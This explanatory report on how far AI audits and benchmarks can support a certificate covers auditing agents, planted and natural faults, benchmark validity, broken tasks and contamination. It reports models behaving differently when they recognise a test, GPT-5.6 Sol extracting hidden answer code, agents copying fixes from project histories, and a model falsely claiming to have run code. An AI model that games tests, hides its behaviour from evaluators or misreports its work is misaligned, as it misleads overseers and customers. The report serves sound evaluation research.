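| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Continuing plain text, with a helper model that writes many prompts | 58.0% |
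| Writing the user's side of the conversation, with the helper | 53.2% |
| Continuing an answer whose opening the auditor supplies, with the helper | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Any of those three techniques without the helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Adjusting internal activity to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The helper mattered because the agent used the tools poorly on its own. Without the helper, the agent never tried plain-text continuation in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Some tools also distracted the agent. Models with activity adjusted towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads. In other cases the agent had good evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. For example, a sparse autoencoder pointed to competitive programming in a model that cheated on programming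 tests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

Tools that examine a model's internals did help the agent find some faults. One model had a planted scepticism about laws to regulate AI. In one version of that model, the agent found the scepticism in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, and 14 with an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's internal activity in words.

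Every model in AuditBench has a planted fault, and the agent is told to find it, so these success rates aren't the detection rates the official needs. If she gave the same agent a sound model, it would still return ten suspicions, and the benchmark doesn't measure how well she could tell them from real findings.

### An audit that finds eight faults out of ten

Suppose an auditing company tries its method on ten models with planted faults and detects the faults in eight. Its detection rate appears to be 80%, but ten is a small sample, and the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 44% to 97%. The company would detect eight or more about one time in 40 if the true rate were 44%, and eight or fewer about as often if it were 97%.

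Suppose also that 10% of submitted models have a hidden fault, and that the method never flags a sound model. By Bayes' rule, a model that passes has a 2.2% chance of being faulty. This chance is 5.8% at one end of the confidence interval and 0.3% at the other.

If the company also flags three out of ten sound models, and both observed rates are accurate, a model that passes has a 3.1% chance of being faulty and a flagged model has only a 23% chance.

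The confidence interval accounts for luck in a sample of ten, but it applies to the faults the company will meet only if the planted faults are typical of them. In AuditBench, the success rate depended heavily on how the behaviour was planted. The average across tools was 51.3% when Sheshadri and colleagues planted a behaviour with documents describing it and used the weaker of two methods to prevent confessions. It was 22.2% when they used example conversations and the stronger method. If the company found natural faults at a rate of 22.2%, a pass would reduce the official's estimate only from 10% to 8%, even with no false alarms.

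### From planted faults to natural ones

Planting a fault usually means training a finished model on a narrow set of examples. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that this can make the fault unrealistically easy to detect. They compared the internal activity of 33 such models with that of their originals on the first few words of unrelated web text. In a model trained on false facts about baking, the difference pointed to words such as "culinary". An AI agent that could see these differences identified the broad subject of the training more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models. Mixing unrelated text into the training mostly removed the traces. The official's auditors might not be able to make this comparison, because it requires a copy of the model from before the fault appeared.

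Szablewski and colleagues tested whether equally strong planted behaviours are easier to detect after some training methods than others. They used seven methods to plant three harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to military matters, and adjusted the training so that each quirk appeared about equally often under every method. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time on average. The average was 10.8% when the researchers had instead worked the quirk into the data of an ordinary training stage, which is closer to how a natural fault might arise. Mixing in unrelated data had no consistent effect here, so it can't be relied on to make planted faults realistic. The models had only about a billion parameters each, and larger ones might behave differently.

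Planted faults can also be unrealistically hard to find. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) showed that planting a fault can damage a model's general abilities. One model had learned to answer only "yes" or "no", so it couldn't explain its decisions to an auditor. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 models with a gentler method and found that one tool for reading internal activity tended to improve most on the models that recovered the most general ability. An auditor's score on planted faults may therefore be too high or too low, and the official can't correct for this without knowing which.

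Auditors can instead be tested on faults that nobody planted, but then someone has to establish the ground truth another way. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) describes one such fault, in a version of the language model OLMo 2 that became much more willing to help with harmful requests when they came with ordinary formatting instructions. The fault came from automatically generated training data. Standard safety tests missed it because their harmful requests don't include such instructions.

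Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, tried one method on both planted and natural faults. The auditor trains the model briefly on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour while allowing only a small random fraction p of its adjustable numbers to change. A model that already has the behaviour should need fewer changes to show it openly. The measure is

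R = (score after training with fraction p) / (score after training with no such limit),

where the score is how strongly the model shows the behaviour on new questions. An R near 1 means that the restricted training worked almost as well as the full version.

This method distinguished the faulty model from the sound one in five pairs of small models where ten kinds of prompting attack could not. It also distinguished seven AuditBench models from their original model. Kane and colleagues had first screened out models that didn't clearly show their planted behaviour, just as mutation testers should discount harmless mutants.

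For a natural fault, Kane and colleagues used a version of the model Qwen that sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. With p at 5%, R was 0.64 for this behaviour and zero for two others, lashing out at users and recommending hard drugs. An earlier search by other researchers had found prompts that triggered the false claims but none that triggered the other two behaviours. This is good evidence that the model makes false claims, but weaker evidence that it lacks the other two faults, since the search could have missed prompts that trigger them. Auditors don't need to know what triggers a behaviour to use the method, but they do need to suspect the behaviour already. Kane and colleagues haven't compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

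### When a model recognises the test

An audit also relies on the model behaving the same way with auditors as with users. A model that can recognise when it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness, may change its behaviour and look safer or less safe than it is. Passing a game with planted faults doesn't show that auditors can cope with this. Cedar and Oak, for example, responded to passwords, which they could do without working out whether they were being tested.

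In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured evaluation awareness by showing models 746 records of conversations and computer tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asking whether each was a test. They chose up to five questions for each model, because a question that works well on one model can work poorly on another. Each record's score is the share of "test" answers it received. They calculated the chance that a random test record scores higher than a random real one, counting ties as half. This is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect recognition.

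The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 highest. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best. The scores depend partly on the choice of real conversations, since every model judged those involving Claude Opus 4.5 the most realistic. Li and colleagues also assumed, without testing it, that the models answer honestly.

Researchers can also read what a model writes while reasoning. In an OpenAI study of six models, described in Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the models wrote that they were being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, depending on the model. They also wrote this in 4.6% to 23.5% of cases from real use, so they sometimes mistook real work for a test. The figures for tests probably underestimate how often the models recognised one, because a model can recognise a test without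 writing that it has.

A third approach looks for signs in a model's internal activity that it recognises a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that simple classifiers could use this activity to distinguish test prompts from real ones in all six models it examined. Anthropic uses internal evidence in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. For Claude Mythos 5.2, it reported signs in 43% of audit transcripts that the model recognised a test and that this influenced a choice. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. In the forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company gives little or no estimate of how much Mythos 5.2's behaviour changed, or in which direction. The official needs this information because 43% could mean many trivial changes or many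 serious ones.

OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared models' behaviour in a test of whether they respect warnings with their behaviour in similar situations in real programming work. All six models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Their behaviour depended on what they thought the test was for. Models respected the warning in 61.3% of attempts where they guessed the purpose correctly, but in 22.8% where they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions, presumably because they took the warning for one of those instructions. The real cases matched the test only approximately, and six models are too few for general conclusions.

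A small experiment suggests that an audit can also understate a fault. In peralice's *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of attempts at a task, but in only 7% when the prompt stated that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same statement lowered the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used one artificial task, and peralice calls the results very tentative. If they hold up, an audit that Fable 5.2 recognised as a test could understate this fault about fivefold. Since OpenAI's test exaggerated a different fault, the official can't apply one correction to every audit. She needs a comparison between test and real use for the model and behaviour in question.

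*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that other researchers have found that a model's statements about being tested have little effect on what it does. It also describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues deliberately trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity until it behaved in the test as it did with real users. Auditors could use such models to check their own corrections for evaluation awareness, though they would again have to ask whether success with a planted fault carries over to a natural one. At least one outside evaluator has declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. For the official, that is equivalent to a verifier's "don't know", and it gives her no grounds for a certificate.

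## Whether a benchmark measures what a certificate claims

A company that wants to show what its model can do usually offers a benchmark score, the share of a fixed set of tasks that the model passes. Suppose a company asks the licensing official to certify that its coding assistant "repairs faults in real software". Its evidence is a score of 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark in which a model changes a real software project and hidden tests are then run on the result.

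A score is reliable if the same model gets about the same result when someone repeats the test on the same tasks or similar ones. The public part of SWE-Bench Pro has 731 tasks, so a score of 80% would have a 95% confidence interval of 77% to 83% if chance in the choice of tasks were the only source of error. A reliable score can still lack construct validity, which means it doesn't measure what it is supposed to measure. For example, if a task's hidden tests reject a correct repair, they will reject it every time, so repeating the test won't reveal the mistake.

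### Evidence for construct validity

*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) takes its standards from psychological testing, where researchers have long had to measure things they can't observe directly. It calls for evidence about what a test contains, how it relates to other measures, and how well it predicts behaviour in use.

Content validity is whether the tasks cover the whole ability or only the part that is easy to test. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs several benchmarks, points out that SWE-bench Verified, an older benchmark related to SWE-Bench Pro, covers only clearly described problems. A firm therefore learns little from its scores about how well a system handles vague reports from staff, such as "the payroll page is acting up."

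A valid score should also agree with other tests of the same ability (convergent evidence) and agree less with tests of different abilities (discriminant evidence). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) looks for both in 56 benchmarks using item response theory. This method from exam design estimates each question's difficulty and each test taker's ability together.

Predictive evidence is closest to the official's question, because her certificate is about repairs at work. To collect it, someone would have to score several assistants on the benchmark, follow them in ordinary use, and check whether the ones with higher scores repaired more faults. Different kinds of evidence don't always agree. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports that, for benchmarks of economically useful work, tests based on the structure of the scores and tests based on prediction supported different conclusions.

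### What 445 benchmark papers did

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed how researchers handle these questions. They started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences and narrowed them down to 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models. Twenty-nine experts then recorded how each one defined, tested and scored the ability in question. The review led to a checklist with eight parts, and the counts show how often researchers already follow some of them:

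1. Define the ability. 78.2% of the articles did, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness".
2. Measure nothing else. In 21.1%, models had to answer in a structured format such as JSON, which can be difficult in itself.
3. Choose representative tasks. In 12.3%, researchers used only data that was easy to obtain.
4. Explain the limits of reused material. 42.6% took tasks from existing benchmarks.
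5. Prepare for models that have already seen the tasks.
6. Use statistics to compare models. Only 16.0% gave uncertainty estimates or ran statistical tests.
7. Analyse the errors that models make.
8. Justify the benchmark's validity. 53.4% gave some evidence for it.

The third point matters even for good tasks. A mathematics exam that forbids calculators uses numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on its questions doesn't predict how the model will do with awkward numbers. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 31.2% of the articles compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting.

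The review stops at 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, including some that appear in product launches. The official therefore can't assume that the benchmark in front of her is better or worse than the average one in the review.

### Separating ability from size

Correlations between benchmark scores are hard to interpret because large models tend to do better than small ones at nearly everything. If scores in arithmetic and translation rise together, the cause may be a shared ability or just size. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) compares three ways of handling this, including latent factor models and scaling-law models. Latent factor models, which psychologists use on human test results, infer hidden abilities from patterns in the scores. They leave out model size, so the main "ability" they find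 in language models largely reflects it. Scaling-law models account for size but leave out measurement error, and end up fitting the quirks of particular benchmarks.

Kearns's alternative, the structured capabilities model, combines the two. In simplified form it is

ability = the part that size predicts + the part that size doesn't predict

score = the effect of the abilities + measurement error.

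Kearns fitted all three models to results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public table of language model scores. The structured model fitted better than the latent factor model on measures that penalise complexity, and the dominant factor that had tracked size disappeared. The structured model also predicted scores on tasks left out of the fit more accurately than the scaling-law model did.

Kearns hopes that many flawed benchmarks can together give a sound estimate because their errors average out. That happens only if the errors are independent. If a company trained its model on the answers to most public benchmarks, those scores are all too high, and so is their average. The thesis also predicts only other benchmark scores, so the official would still need evidence that any of these scores predict repairs at work.

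### Wrong items

Sometimes the test itself is wrong. Before OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in 2024, three experts reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems from 12 Python projects, and OpenAI kept 500 of the problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports a second review of 138 of those 500, the ones that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

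The 59.4% applies only to the hard problems. The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4% of the full set, which is still above Epoch AI's earlier outside estimate of 5% to 10%. The true share may be higher, because the audit excluded every problem that o3 usually passed. Auditing failures mostly finds tests that reject right answers, so finding tests that accept wrong ones requires examining solutions that passed.

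Mathematics benchmarks have wrong items too, even though their answers look easier to check. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in FrontierMath, and each problem takes a specialist hours or days, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* stated that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people checked the results, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350.

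A wrong answer key mostly lowers scores, because a model that solves the problem gets no credit and a wrong answer will seldom match the key by luck. One public problem was worded wrongly, and several models gave the answer 281718171540, which Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* acknowledges was right for the problem as written. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a secondary account, reports that scores rose across the board after the correction while the rankings stayed much the same. A buyer could therefore have used the old version to choose between two models, but a certifier couldn't have relied on it, because a certificate usually states that a model reaches a certain level, and the scores changed.

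### Passing broken tasks

When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but it withdrew the recommendation five months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents, supervised by a researcher, then confirmed 200 as broken, while a separate group of engineers, five to a task, counted 249 broken tasks. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Over the preceding eight months, the best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3%.

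At first sight these figures conflict. If 30% of the tasks are broken, about 512 are sound, but a score of 80.3% means 587 passes. Even a model that passed every sound task must have passed at least 75 broken ones as well. The explanation is that a broken task isn't necessarily impossible, and some faults make a task easier. OpenAI sorts the faults into four types:

| Fault | Usual effect | Example |
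|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | Reject right answers | The tests require a function with a particular name that the task never mentions |
| Underspecified task | Rejects right answers | The task describes one problem, and the tests check the repair of three |
| Misleading task | Rejects right answers | The task asks for "is not one of", and the tests expect the result for "is one of" |
| Low-coverage tests | Accept wrong answers | The task is to let people register without an email address, and every test supplies one |

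The first two examples come from OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified. The others come from *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a forum post that reports an audit of 100 random SWE-Bench Pro tasks, done with Claude's help the day after OpenAI recommended that benchmark.

Low-coverage tests explain many of the extra passes, but not all. The engineers named them as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, about 69 tasks. They judged 482 tasks sound, so a model that passed 587 must have passed at least 105 broken ones, and at least 36 of those had some other main fault. A model can pass an overly strict test by guessing the required name from the project's naming conventions, or because it has seen the original repair.

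The official wants to know the model's score on the sound tasks alone. That score is 72% if the model passed all 219 broken tasks, and 100% if it passed only 75 of them. Anyone with a list of the broken tasks could work out the exact figure, but OpenAI didn't publish the list, as Ganhotra (2026) complains in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*.

For a certificate, lenient tests do more harm than strict ones because they let faulty work pass. Researchers at Northwestern University measured this effect on repairs to security bugs, as reported in Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (2026). Many benchmarks for such repairs check only whether the input that used to crash the program still does. For 112 real bugs, the researchers added the tests that each project's maintainers had written for the repair. Patches from the newest model they tried stopped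 the crash in about 90% of cases but passed the maintainers' tests in only about 61%. One patch for the programming language PHP stopped the crash by rejecting any unusual input, including input that PHP is supposed to handle.

Maintainers' tests can also fail correct repairs. In one case, an agent wrote a correct repair and its own test, but the test clashed with the maintainers' file, so the benchmark counted the repair as a failure.

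### Detecting contamination

Contamination means that a model was trained on the test tasks or their answers. Public benchmarks are especially prone to it because companies train models on text and code from the internet. Evaluators can look for contamination in several ways.

The most direct test for contamination is to ask the model to recite the material. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 could see the problem and the original repair, and could change its approach over 15 turns. A second model judged how much the answers revealed, and in the strongest cases another check confirmed that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away itself. All three models could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so from a task's ID alone. Reciting an answer is strong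 evidence of contamination, but failing to recite it is only weak evidence against, since a model may have learned something useful from a repair without being able to repeat it.

Evaluators can also check whether a model used knowledge that the task doesn't supply. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a setting called edit_only, which the task never clearly specified. The model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the setting from a later version of the software.

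Another approach compares familiar tasks with unfamiliar ones. Ganhotra cites work by Riddell, Ni and Cohan, who found gaps of 32% to 62.5% between models' performance on the programming questions most and least similar to training data. Contamination may not explain the whole gap, because common types of question may also be easier. Bean and colleagues mention a cleaner comparison, in which researchers wrote new problems similar to those in GSM8K, a well-known set of school mathematics problems. Models did significantly worse on the new problems.

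FrontierMath allowed such a comparison from the start. OpenAI paid for its development and has exclusive access to part of it, while Epoch AI holds back the rest. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 problems (18%) in the part that OpenAI could see and 10 (50%) in the held-out part, and finds no evidence of over-fitting. The result is reassuring, but the much higher score on the held-out problems suggests that they were easier, which could hide a modest advantage on the problems OpenAI could see. Comparing the gap with that of another company's model would help separate the effect of difficulty from that of access.

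Benchmark makers can prepare for contamination by adding a canary string, a unique line of random text, to their files. Developers can use it to filter those files out of their training data, and a model that can reproduce the string was probably trained on them.

None of these methods would detect a model that finds the answer during the test. In the Northwestern study, one agent with web search fetched the official repair within its first four actions, and another found a closely related repair in the project's history and copied it almost line for line. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. A human programmer would search the history too, but when the history contains the answer,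 the benchmark measures the ability to search rather than the ability to repair software.

### Test conditions

A model takes a benchmark through a harness, the software that presents the tasks, passes on the model's actions and decides what the model can remember between steps. ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions, shows how much this can matter. The score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people need. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for the same model on two harnesses, at six settings for how much it reasons before acting:

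| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

On the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes from one step to the next. The Provider Adapter also preserves its private reasoning, and it condenses a long history instead of discarding the oldest part. Astra did better on the Provider Adapter with no reasoning effort than on the Standard harness at maximum effort.

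OpenAI had noticed the problem in July, when an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, got surprisingly low scores. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness threw away the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Turning on the same two aids raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

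OpenAI had an obvious interest in the higher score, but its complaint was reasonable, because its own products use these settings. ARC Prize's choice was also reasonable, because testing every company's models on the same plain harness allows fair comparisons. It now reports both results, but comparing a score from one harness with a score from the other is misleading. Many reports of Astra's launch compared its 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the outlet's own coverage made the same comparison.

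The official needs the score from the harness that most resembles the product. The Provider Adapter result is more relevant if the company sells an assistant that keeps its reasoning, but the Standard result may be closer to what customers get if they connect the model to their own software and that software discards the reasoning. Instructions also affect the score. In the Northwestern study, just telling the agent how to build and test the code raised its success rate on C and C++ bugs by 20 percentage points. A model that detects that the benchmark is a test may also behave differently in use.

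### When a model cheats

Even with the tasks and the harness fixed, the result depends on how evaluators score unusual attempts. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. The time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

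| Treatment of cheating | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | |

Leaving out the attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which is why that interval is so wide. METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers robust.

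Whether to count cheating as failure depends on what the certificate claims. If it claims that the assistant does useful work, cheating should count as failure, since a customer gains nothing from a program that fools its tests. But if it claims that the model is too weak to do something dangerous, counting cheating as failure could lead an official to accept a false claim, because a model that cheated on a long task might have been able to do it honestly. A cautious official would start from the highest estimate. Here that estimate is too unreliable to use, so METR relied on other benchmark scores and long-term trends to judge that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals.

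### Validating a grader

The benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed most often marked an answer by checking whether it exactly matched the right one. Exact matching doesn't work for essays or medical advice, so 17.1% of the benchmarks used a language model to grade at least some tasks. To validate such a grader, researchers have people mark a sample of the same answers without seeing the model's marks, and then compare the two sets of marks.

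Suppose a grader and a person each pass 85 of 100 answers and agree on 90:

| | Person passes | Person fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader passes | 80 | 5 | 85 |
| Grader fails | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

Agreement of 90% sounds impressive, but a grader that passed everything without reading it would agree with the person 85% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p is the observed agreement and e is the agreement expected by chance, then

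κ = (p − e) / (1 − e).

Two markers who each pass 85% of answers at random will both pass an answer with probability 0.85 × 0.85 and both fail it with probability 0.15 × 0.15, so the agreement expected by chance, e, is 0.745. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or 0.61. Perfect agreement would give a kappa of 1, and the grader that passes everything gets 0.

Kappa still treats both kinds of error alike, but the official cares more about bad answers that pass. The person failed 15 answers, and the grader passed five of those. If the person is right, the grader's false acceptance rate is 33%, but the sample is so small that the 95% confidence interval runs from 12% to 62%. Researchers can get a more precise estimate by having people mark many more bad answers, even if good ones are far more common in the benchmark.

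These calculations assume the person's marks are correct, but people make mistakes too. If two people each mark 5% of answers wrongly, and their mistakes are independent, they will agree with each other only about 90% of the time. A perfect grader would agree with each of them 95% of the time. So before asking for a better grader, the official should find out how often the human markers agree with each other. Measuring how often two language models agree is no substitute, because they may make the same mistakes.

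Experts disagree even about fairly technical questions. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, the engineers agreed with the AI agents' judgments in 74% of the cases the agents had flagged. Bean and colleagues had two reviewers read 46 of their 445 articles, and the average agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.524, so their counts of what benchmark papers do are also somewhat uncertain. That figure is a Brennan–Prediger kappa, which assumes that markers who guess choose each option equally often. For the grader above, this formula would give 0.80 instead of 0.61, so kappas from different studies are comparable only if they use the same formula.

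Markers can disagree without any of them being wrong. If six out of ten find an answer harmful, the other four may have a different idea of harm, and a majority vote would hide that. Bean and colleagues recommend using scores that show the variation and checking whether the markers represent the people affected.

Help Net Security's *AWS puts AI vulnerability detection to the test* (2026) describes a benchmark from AWS, Amazon's cloud company, in which models must tell vulnerable code from safe code that looks dangerous. Several reviewers check each label without seeing one another's decisions, and if a dispute survives further review, AWS moves the sample to an unscored set. In a final check, people examined 100 random scored samples and found no wrong labels, which by the formula for failure-free tests puts the error rate below 3% with 95% confidence.

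The labels are probably good, but AWS removed disputed cases to get them, and a customer's software will contain such cases. AWS also discarded samples that models classified easily, so a model that raises false alarms on a third of the benchmark's safe samples may do much better on ordinary code.

### What a score needs to support a certificate

Ganhotra proposes that every published leaderboard should have an audit trail. For each score, the trail would give the results of any review of the tasks, the unstated requirements in the tests, the checks for leaked answers, and a second score on the cleaner part of the benchmark. Companies' internal benchmarks would have to meet the same standard. OpenAI, for example, launched GPT-5.5 with a score of 73.1% on an internal coding benchmark whose contents it didn't disclose, so nobody outside the company can check the score.

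The official would need more than this trail to certify the product, because the trail covers only the quality of the test. She should ask for the harness and settings, the rule for scoring cheating, the grader's false acceptance rate, and evidence that the score predicts performance in use. If the company has no such evidence, she can certify something narrower, for example that the assistant passed a stated share of sound tasks from named open-source projects on a given date.

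She should also consider who has looked for faults. The ones described above came to light in different ways:

| Fault | Effect on scores | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| Strict tests in SWE-bench Verified | Too low | OpenAI, maker of the benchmark and of models that take it |
| Contamination of SWE-bench Verified | Too high | OpenAI |
| Lenient tests in SWE-Bench Pro | Too high | The forum post's author, an outsider, and later OpenAI, a user |
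| Solutions copied from project histories | Too high | Artificial Analysis, a user |
| Errors in FrontierMath | Mostly too low | Epoch AI, the maker |
| Lost reasoning in ARC-AGI-3 | Too low for the product | OpenAI, a user whose models scored badly |
| Cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol | Too high if counted | METR, an outside evaluator using its own tasks |

A company has a stronger reason to look for faults in a benchmark when its model scores badly than when it scores well. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing evidence against its own high scores, but its audit of SWE-bench Verified began with the problems that its model failed. Outsiders can be quicker to find faults. The forum post warned about lenient tests in SWE-Bench Pro five months before OpenAI withdrew its recommendation, and a commenter who had audited the whole set reports raising the problem with the benchmark's maintainers and getting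 no reply.

The official can look for undeserved passes herself if the company gives her the assistant's work. She would draw 59 passed tasks at random and pay an engineer of her own choosing to read each repair. If all 59 really fix the fault, she can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the assistant's passes are undeserved.

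## When a second checker counts as independent

The engineer who reads the 59 repairs is a second check on the benchmark's hidden tests. How much her reading adds depends on how many faults she notices that the tests miss.

Suppose two checkers each miss a fault with probability p. Score each miss as 1 and each catch as 0, and let r be the correlation between the two checkers' scores over many faults. If r is 0, a miss by one checker gives no information about the other. If r is 1, they always miss the same faults. The chance that both miss a fault is

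P(both miss) = p² + r p(1 − p).

The first term is the chance that two independent checkers both miss a fault, and the second is what the correlation adds. If p is 5%, both checkers miss 0.25% of faults when r is 0 and 1.7% when r is 0.3. When r is 1, they both miss 5%, so the second checker catches nothing that the first missed. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT shared the auto_LiRPA library, so r was in effect 1 for the pooling bug in that library.

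Dividing the formula by p gives the second checker's miss rate on faults the first checker missed, p + r(1 − p). When r is 0.3, this rate is 33.5%, so the second checker catches only about two thirds of those faults, although it catches 95% of faults overall.

Correlation between checkers' misses raises their joint miss rate proportionally more when the checkers are good. If each misses one fault in a thousand, two independent checkers would both miss one in a million, but two with r = 0.3 would both miss about one in 3,300. A mediocre second checker can therefore be better than a good one if its mistakes are unrelated to the first checker's. For example, if a tool misses 5% of faults, adding a reviewer who independently misses 20% lowers the joint miss rate to 1%, while adding a second tool that also misses 5%, with r = 0.3, lowers it only to 1.7%.

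### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Engineers studied this problem in the 1980s because of N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a computer takes the majority answer. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed why the programs tend to fail together even if the teams never communicate.

Let θ(x) be the share of programmers whose program would fail on input x. If someone picks two programmers at random, both of their programs fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs that occur in use gives

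P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ.

The programs fail independently only if the variance is zero, meaning that practically every input is equally hard. Suppose half of all programmers get a certain 10% of inputs wrong, and nobody gets the rest wrong. Each program then fails on 5% of inputs on average, but two programs both fail on 2.5%, ten times the 0.25% expected if they failed independently. This corresponds to an r of 0.47 in the earlier formula.

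Majority voting can increase the error rate on the hardest inputs. If 60% of programmers get an input wrong, a majority of three programs is wrong 65% of the time, and this figure approaches 100% as more programs are added.

The variance can't be negative, so in this model separate teams never do better than independence. Two different methods can, because the faults that are hard for one to find may be easy for the other. Suppose half the faults are in image classifiers and half in aircraft controllers. If one method misses 10% of the faults in classifiers and none in controllers, and the other does the reverse, each misses 5% overall but they never miss the same fault. This is the main argument for a second check that uses a different kind of reasoning.

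Testing two verifiers on the same benchmark may make them less independent. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a trade-off in which debugging makes each program more reliable but may make the programs less diverse. If the developers of both verifiers fix every bug the benchmark exposes, the only bugs left in either one are those the benchmark can't expose.

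### Knight and Leveson's experiment

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested the assumption directly. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from one specification, without discussing the work with each other. Each program read simulated radar data and determined whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Knight and Leveson accepted a program only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all the programs on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a 28th program, which had already passed several million tests.

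Six of the programs never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together in about 127 of the million tests. In fact, this happened in 1,255 tests, and in two of them eight programs failed at once. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of them. If these two programs had failed independently, they would probably have had no failures in common.

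Some of these programs contained the same mistake. To decide whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can check whether the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot about 180 degrees. But Knight and Leveson add in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that many of the faults behind joint failures looked unrelated, and some were in completely different parts of the programs. This fits Eckhardt and Lee's explanation that programs can fail together because the same inputs are hard for all of them, even if their mistakes are different.

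Combining the programs still helped. The reply gives an average failure rate of 0.004% for groups of three, about a seventeenth of the rate for single programs. If the programs had failed independently, the rate for groups of three would have been roughly 0.0001%.

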